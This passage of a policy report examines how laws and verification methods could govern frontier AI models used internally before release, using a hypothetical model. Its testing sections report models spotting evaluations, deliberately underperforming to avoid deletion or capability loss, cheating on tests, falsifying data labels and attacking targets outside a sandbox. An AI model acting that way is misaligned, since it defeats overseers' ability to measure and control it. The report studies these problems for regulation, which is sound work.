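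The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Andrš argued in September 2026 that companies cannot assume that a model is outside the Act's scope because it stays in-house. That is sound advice for a company's lawyers, but it does not show that the Act applies.

Kwon and Casper also think that Recital 97 would cover most internal models, but they cite Pistillo for this, so their reading is not independent. They write that the EU would not receive detailed reports on models used only internally, because the code of practice requires those reports only when a company places a model on the market. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the reports should be due for these models too.

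### California and New York: no release, but some duties

The two state laws are clearer. Much like SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. It excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so Heron's maker could let outsiders test Heron without deploying it. Because the company never deploys Heron, neither law requires it to publish a transparency report on the model.

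Both laws address internal use separately, and Kwon and Casper call them the most explicit attempts to do so among the rules they studied. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must also send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. Under SB 53, the developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, whereas New York has to agree to the change. On the default schedule, officials would receive two or three summaries over the eight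 months, and these ought to cover Heron. The public would see the framework, but perhaps nothing about Heron itself.

Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether the word refers to how long staff use the model, how many other systems they connect it to, or how far the company relies on its work. None of the sixteen definitions in the current RAISE text covers it.

The lack of a definition of "extensive" has a limited effect, because in the RAISE text the word applies only to the review that accompanies a decision about using the model. The duty to send summaries covers "internal use", whether or not it is extensive. A company would also struggle to argue that eight months of using a model to build its successor was not extensive use. It is less clear whether the word applies when a dozen engineers start trying a new model on real work before any formal decision about using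 it. New York's new AI office can write rules to implement the law, so it could define the word without going back to the legislature.

The phrase "any assessment" may be a bigger weakness. The company decides in its own framework how to assess internal risks, and must follow it. If the framework requires only a light assessment, the state will receive a summary of that.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment defines a large developer by revenue instead of computation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The amended text contains all the internal-use provisions that Kwon and Casper described. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027,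 so it would not cover internal use that ended before then.

New York goes further than California in one respect, because a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. This rule regulates development, since the company has to file before it trains a model there. The rule is mild, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million for a first failure to send a required safety document.

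The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act also limits the law to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. If Heron's maker moved all its work on the model to California and gave its New York engineers other jobs, the law would no longer apply to Heron.

### SB 1047: duties before the first training step

SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, would have dealt with Heron much more directly. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed protections against theft and misuse, a way to carry out a full shutdown, and a written safety and security protocol.

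The bill also required an assessment before the developer used the model for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could neither use the model for those other purposes nor release it. Using Heron to work on a successor goes beyond training and evaluating Heron, so the assessment would have been due before the eight months started. A court would not have had to decide whether the use was extensive or whether Heron had reached a market, though it might have had to decide what made a risk unreasonable.

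Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

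Newsom did not single out the duties before training as the problem. His complaint about high-risk settings resembles the case for use rules, because it concerns what people do with a model. His complaint about size is harder to reconcile with his signing SB 53 exactly a year later, since that law has the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and its ban on using a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It covers broadly the same models, and the main change is that it requires less of the companies.

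### Development or use: who may make the rules

In the United States, the line between development and use could also determine which government may regulate AI. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and laws on deployed AI systems, including how companies offer them and how people use them.

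The newer draft was much narrower than an earlier attempt, a ten-year pause on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, recounts that vote and expects the newer draft to have its greatest effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a law that requires changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release would be harder to classify.

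Heron would be one of the hard cases. California could defend its quarterly summaries as a rule on use, since engineers are using a finished model to do their jobs. The company could answer that it never deployed Heron, so nothing it did came after deployment, and that the work was done solely to develop another model. Both descriptions are accurate, so a judge would have to choose between them, and the ruling would determine whether California could ask about Heron at all.

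The draft would have regulated internal use through federal duties modelled on the state laws, including a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from a company's own use of its models. It also went beyond SB 53 and the RAISE Act by requiring large developers to hire licensed independent auditors. Federal rules would therefore have replaced state rules, but only if Congress had passed the whole draft and not just the bar on state laws.

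Congress has not passed the Great American AI Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described the text as a way to gather comments before a formal bill. Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. On 23 July the sponsors introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner described in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as the legislative text for one part of the draft. In their summary, the sponsors still referred to uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

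Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the news site Transformer. Neither the bill nor the June draft had become law.

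## Technical studies: can an outsider check a training run?

The EU's notification duty and California's threshold both depend on a number that the company calculates itself. An inspector needs evidence from another source to catch a company that reports a false number.

Suppose Heron's maker tells a regulator that it has trained nothing above 10^25 FLOP. An inspector first has to find out whether a large run took place, on the company's own chips or someone else's, and if so, how large it was. The training data may matter too, because a rule could forbid training on certain material, such as code for breaking into computers. Finally, the inspector has to confirm that the model the company presents came from the run it describes.

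*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared computing. The inspector has to check that the company's account of its declared computing is true, and also show that the known data centres did no other computing and that no hidden ones exist. Ruling out undeclared computing is harder because it means proving a negative. The paper covers only computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months.

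### Inspecting a sample of chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) presents the most detailed early design. He assumes that a company may break the rules, but only if it expects to get away with it. His design has three parts.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights. Occasionally, at random moments, the chip's firmware (the basic software that controls it) would pause the chip and copy its piece into the company's storage. The firmware would also calculate a hash of the piece, a short code that changes if the piece changes. The chip would keep the hash where the company could not alter it. The weights would stay secret, but the company could not later substitute different ones.

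An inspector can learn nothing from one piece of the weights alone, so the company would also keep a record of each training run, containing the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and a series of checkpoints. The same starting weights, data and settings lead to almost the same result, so the inspector would pick a few stretches between neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training for those stretches, and see whether the result came close to the next checkpoint. This avoids repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original. Shavit suggests protecting trade secrets by doing this on a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

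In the last part, governments would keep a directory of who owns each advanced chip, starting at the factory. Shavit thought this was feasible because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

Random choice keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose Heron's maker owns a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, to train the model. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of having had nothing to do with the run. If the inspector examines 300 chips, the probability of finding at least one that took part is:

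1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

So the inspector has about a 95% chance of discovering the run after examining 0.03% of the company's chips.

This calculation assumes that the directory lists every chip, that the company cannot influence which ones the inspector picks, and that every chip in the run carries evidence the inspector can read and recognise. Shavit relaxes the last assumption slightly. If a chip saves a copy once every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding at least one copy after 30 days, which lowers the chance of discovery in the example to about 94%. The share of the company's chips used in the run matters far more. If the run used only 0.1% of them, 300 inspections would find it about 26% of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 inspections for a 95% chance.

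Shavit's general formula for the number of inspections is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm / T

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each period of Tm days, and p is the desired probability of discovery. H is the size of run that matters, in FLOP, T is its length in days, C is the number of chips the company owns, a is the FLOP each chip can do in a day, and f is the number of copies each chip saves per day. The fraction H / (a × T × C) is the share of the company's chips that the run must have used, which was 1% in the example.

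Shavit calculates that a 90% chance of discovering a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days would take about 60 inspections a year at a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 771. Strictly, these figures apply to runs that reach twice the stated size, because copies from the first half could have come from a run that stopped at the limit.

He also estimates how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of 10^25 FLOP. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

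Shavit presented this as a design with open problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. People also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and there was no simple way to specify which jobs the firmware should record. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the company let inspectors monitor. Chip inspections also could not track a finished model once someone had copied its weights.

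Howard's objection that people could train large models on linked gaming computers applies here too. Shavit agrees that policing personal computers would be unacceptable, and leaves them out of his system. He assumes that the largest runs will need data-centre chips, because ordinary chips would be much less efficient. His system would therefore miss small runs, and the smallest run it could reliably detect depends on how much unmonitored hardware exists.

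### Linking a model to its training data

The training record was the weakest part of the 2023 design because nobody had a proven way to detect a false one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed and tested some methods in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

One uses a quirk of training. A model predicts text slightly better just after it has trained on that text, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it by comparing the model's average error on text it has never seen with its error on a particular passage:

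memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this passage

Suppose the company says that Heron read a certain batch of articles between its 40th and 41st checkpoints. Heron's memorisation of those articles should then jump at the 41st checkpoint. If it does not, the record is probably false. The inspector can run this test on 1% of the data and repeat the training only for stretches that look suspicious.

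The other main method makes it hard to invent a false training history that ends in the right weights. The company must calculate a hash from the whole dataset and use it to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset would change the entire order, so the company cannot arrange the data to steer the model towards weights chosen in advance.

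Choi and colleagues tried these methods on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The methods caught all the known types of false record they tested. The memorisation effect became clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for a model like Heron, although Heron has 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

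The new tests require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining of suspicious stretches. For Heron that would be 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.5 times what GPT-3 took to train in 2020. A government could pay for that, but it would need its own substantial computing facility, with hardware similar to the company's.

The methods offer no mathematical guarantee. They can miss small additions to the training data, which matters if a small amount of dangerous material is enough to break a rule. The inspector also needs access to the company's data, code and weights, and Choi and colleagues left confidentiality to later work. The most serious gap for current models is reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during training, so the company cannot fix the data and their order in advance.

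### What researchers had built by the end of 2026

Baker and colleagues described six ways to check compliance, each of which could in principle work alone. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

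In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews with relatively little preparation. How well these work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress, and many of the devices did not yet exist. This assessment was about rival states. A regulator that supervises a handful of companies in its own country is better placed, because employees can come forward without facing a hostile government.

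The most visible progress since then has been in sensors. A chip draws current in a different pattern when it is training a model than when it is answering customers' requests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its activity. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, even when he had disguised the training in one of five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

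This is a working device, but using it in a data centre would be much harder. If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour, though they could look for alarms raised by many chips at once. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. The detector also needs honest and complete recordings of permitted work, and without them it can miss training with no sign that anything is wrong.

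Kimpson summarises two other studies from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp used a chip's current to tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with readings from nine types of chip. Both methods did worse against some unfamiliar kinds of disguised training, and in the worst case detection fell to 43%.

Inspectors may not get access to individual chips, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what inspectors could learn from a meter on the cable into the building. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and communication among the chips about once a second, which makes the facility's power use rise and fall. Their program tracks this rhythm as its speed changes. When the operator hid nothing, the program detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The program needs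 only two meter readings a second.

The best disguise in the study hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient. In small training experiments, the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. If the same held for Heron, its training would take between 7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^25. But all the power readings came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

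A power meter can show that training took place and help an inspector estimate a site's total computing, but it cannot show which data the company used or which model it produced. To check those, the inspector needs training records of the kind that Choi and colleagues studied.

Another approach is to audit how a company divides up its computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. The auditor would also need to know which jobs count as making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out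 that the simplest robust answer is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that allows safety research and serving customers, but companies and auditors would have more to argue about.

These methods work best on companies and buildings the inspector already knows about. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that the leading AI developers together probably held less than half of the world's AI computing power. Regulators who watched only those developers would miss most of the chips. Shavit's proposed chip directory would help fill this gap, but governments would have to cooperate to create it.

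### Why a compute threshold loses its meaning

Even with perfect inspections, a limit written in FLOP covers less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many models and tests on a single scale so that they could compare models from different years. They put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a certain level of ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the computation needed after t years is:

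10^26 / 6^t

After one year, that is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold. After about fifteen months, it also falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Training efficiency does not improve at the same yearly rate for every model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer may therefore gain less than the sixfold figure suggests. Efficiency is still clearly improving, and the companies that gain most are the ones the laws are mainly meant to cover.

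In December 2026 Kaplan of Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also covers his statement. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to better algorithms, though he calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

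The low figures do not result from leaving out reinforcement learning. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figures include post-training. Vladimir Nesov noted in the same discussion that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26.

Kaplan also said that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had typically been too high. Nesov, for example, had guessed that one series of Claude models took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips to train, and he halved that estimate after the announcement. Companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so a regulator without inspection powers would have to make the same kind of guess.

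McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate rivals. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about fifteen months of progress.

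Computation at the time of use causes a different problem, because a company can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws built around the scale of pre-training would become less effective as companies relied more on such methods. When better models came mainly from bigger training runs, regulators could watch the few companies that bought huge numbers of chips and roughly predict what each new run would produce. Caputo expected other ways of improving models to bring in more companies and make progress harder to predict.

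He also reported signs that gains from pre-training were running out, but Kaplan's charts show that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's pre-training results have kept improving. The legal problem remains, because the EU's threshold counts "cumulative" computation used for training, and only a very generous reading would include the computation a model uses while answering a customer.

### Using the threshold as a first filter

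Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds for a more limited purpose. They think crossing one should lead to closer examination, such as testing the model and assessing its risks, and the results should determine which precautions the company must take. They also think regulators should update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Unlike most alternatives, a compute threshold can be applied before the model is finished and ready to test.

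Their argument works well for large but harmless models, because the only consequence is that the company bears the cost of an examination that finds nothing alarming. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine them. Kaplan's figures suggest that these models are now the more urgent problem for a threshold of 10^26.

A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also catch many others. Reaching a given level of ability takes less computation every year, but companies also spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warns that a fixed threshold will cover a large number of models unless regulators raise it over time. That advice conflicts with Anthropic's proposal to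 lower it. Raising the threshold keeps the list of regulated models short, but regulators would have to lower it to keep covering models of the same ability as training becomes more efficient.

A revenue or spending test, like the one SB 53 uses for its heavier duties, could reduce the number of developers covered without raising the compute threshold, but it would not make smaller training runs easier to find. In Shavit's calculations for a company with 100,000 chips, detecting runs of about 10^25 FLOP takes nearly thirteen times as many inspections as detecting runs of about 10^26.

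## Experiments: can tests on unfinished models trigger a rule?

The size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the model can do, so a lawmaker might prefer to base the rule on a test. Suppose the law requires a company to stop training if a checkpoint can break into a simulated company network without help and does not refuse to. Heron's maker tests one checkpoint a week during the twelve weeks of pre-training, and an inspector sees the results.

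Heron learns to refuse only in post-training, so until then the rule depends on ability alone. Afterwards, the helpful-only version could still break the rule. Some safety research also needs a dangerous model. CFG notes that developers may create one deliberately to improve their safety methods, and compares this to gain-of-function research in biology. A rule that covered every version would stop this research too.

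Testers who want to know what a model can do also try to stop refusals from lowering its score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says in its *Incident Report* that it tests models with some safety filters switched off. OpenAI counts refusals as successes on some tests to get an upper limit on the model's ability, according to its safety documentation, quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. This is cautious, but a model that refused every question would get a perfect score, and under a rule based on ability alone, the company would have to stop training it.

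### How much ability a test can miss

A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain":

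gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation that trained the model, and C′ is the computation that would have produced the same improvement through more training. For most of the techniques the gain was above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original computation. In one case, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

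With a gain of 5, Heron would perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, though, and many of the gains applied to only one kind of task. Companies now build some of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into post-training. An early checkpoint lacks them, so this gap matters most for the tests the imagined rule relies on.

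Finished models can also do more than a standard test shows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual to work on each problem and let them submit more than one answer. Six models took the four tests below, and the gains are averages.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
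|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. The hacking results are more relevant to the rule. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so the test didn't measure how well they could do with more tokens.

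Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means acting at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. A lawmaker would have to guess its size. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often make better use of large budgets, so a buffer large enough for one generation may be too small for the next.

Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI's cybersecurity tests. If Heron found the solution online, its score would not show that it could break into the network unaided, although finding the solution might itself take worrying skills.

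### Whether early checkpoints give a warning

Weekly tests would work better if dangerous abilities developed gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies small language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. It examines ten training runs of each size, each with different random starting weights. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, a model's chance of giving the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different points in different runs, and some of the smallest models never learned the task.

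Those checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. The same share of Heron's twelve weeks would be about 14 hours, so a weekly test could easily come days after the jump. However, breaking into a network takes many skills, so the ability to do it may improve more smoothly than a single simple skill.

Researchers can sometimes predict a sudden jump in a model's abilities. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models and watched for an internal pattern that develops before the ability to continue repeated text. The pattern predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would acquire the ability, typically with about 15% of training still to go before it appeared. For Heron, that would be nearly two weeks' notice. Howe then tested the method, unchanged, on new models with different settings, and the ability appeared within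 the predicted window in 19 of 20 runs.

In another artificial language, the same alarm went off in all ten runs in which Howe had made the ability impossible to learn. Combining two signals removed these false alarms. The method needs a known internal sign for each ability, and Howe claims the result only for small models, so a regulator could not yet use it to predict hacking skill.

Post-training adds more uncertainty, because a checkpoint that fails a task may succeed after reinforcement learning. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested whether one post-trained version of a model could be used to predict which problems another version would learn to solve. The median correlation was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another, which is better than guessing but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

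### Models that recognise a test

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, as Cohen and Janků feared. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement of models' ability to recognise tests, which Needham and colleagues published in 2025. Needham's team showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents.

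Li and colleagues, who include two AISI researchers, repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and chose the most revealing questions for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's private traffic. A model that can tell a test from a real conversation when asked may also never consider the difference unprompted.

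Many models raise the question of whether they are being tested without being prompted. Li and colleagues recount Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version for deception. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as possible. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

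A model's written reasoning does not always reveal that it has recognized a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition inside a model and found them in 26% of problems from one coding test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Testing earlier in training may not avoid the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined published checkpoints of the Olmo models and found that the base models already represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently. The difference became clearer after the first stage of fine-tuning.

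It is less certain how much recognising a test changes what models do. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that when OpenAI and Apollo suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, it acted covertly more often. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic also reported only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5, although the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones. More realistic tests also help. The UK AI Security Institute largely removed the clues in its test environment by making the set-up more like real use, though the task itself can still reveal that it is a test.

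### What a pass or a failure is worth in law

Vishwarupe and colleagues use invented figures to show how a model could pass a test and still break the rule. A model schemes in 5% of tests, and the legal limit is 10%. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is:

5% + 20% = 25%

Averaging the results of more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Testers need to compare the model's behaviour in test-like conditions with its behaviour in conditions close to real use.

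A model's success at a dangerous task is much stronger evidence than its failure, especially under a rule that penalises high scores. If Heron breaks into the simulated network without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, it may have underperformed on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model, during a chemistry test, read a hidden note warning that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities. A law that stops training after a high score would give the company, and possibly the model, a similar incentive.

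Bad behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than success at a task. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that everything might be simulated. AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. It noted that they would be weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation.

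Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, so controlling the data instead might not prevent misalignment.

### What companies' own tests have caught

Despite these problems, testing before release has caught a good deal. Anthropic's tests throughout training revealed the rise in Sonnet 4.5's awareness. Apollo found that Astra had falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 runs for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a large difference between two models shows that the test measures something, even if the rates in real use are higher.

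Tests and monitoring can also lead a company to act. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It soon determined that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "Critical", and added further safeguards. Astra models now have to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely, and OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new requirements. It also monitors training runs in which the model uses tools, and the monitoring system can alert employees who have the power to stop a run. This is close to the imagined stopping rule, except that the company chooses the standard and can change it.

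OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) requires the compulsory test before internal use rather than at regular intervals. Weekly tests would take little computation. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking exercises, at 50 million tokens an attempt, would take at most 17.75 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, Heron would need about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.04% of its training computation. Preparing the checkpoints could take much more. If the company used 1% of the training computation to fine-tune each checkpoint before its test, twelve weekly tests would add 12% to the training computation.

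### A fixed trigger or an expert board

With a fixed trigger, the company knows in advance what will stop its training, and it has a harder time talking a regulator out of acting. But to make results comparable, the law would have to specify the tools, the number of tokens, the amount of fine-tuning and the treatment of refusals. Those details would soon be out of date, and a company could train its model to do badly on the listed tasks while leaving similar abilities intact.

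Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose the law lists 20 dangerous tasks, and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly recording a success because of cheating or a grading error. Over twelve weeks there would be 240 tests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99^240 ≈ 0.91

Somebody would therefore have to examine the alarms before ordering a company to stop. A board of experts could read the transcripts, ask for the test to be repeated with better tools and consider any signs that the model recognised the test. Apollo used this kind of judgement when it assessed Astra. The model might have passed under a rule based only on the rate of misbehaviour, but Apollo considered the low rate weak evidence.

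A board has weaknesses too. Companies could not predict its decisions as easily, and its members might lack the necessary knowledge or depend on the industry for work. They would also need time to deliberate. Apollo had three days with Astra, and a training run can change a model considerably before a board reaches a decision.

A rule could combine a fixed trigger with a board's judgment by setting the trigger well below the danger level and having it start a review instead of stopping the run. The company would secure the weights and keep the model out of internal use until the board decided. Anderljung and colleagues similarly proposed repeating a risk assessment when there is significant new information about a model's abilities. But the board could review only the versions it knew about, so the company would have to tell it about the helpful-only model as well as the one it planned to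 sell.

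## Incident reports: harm done before release in 2026

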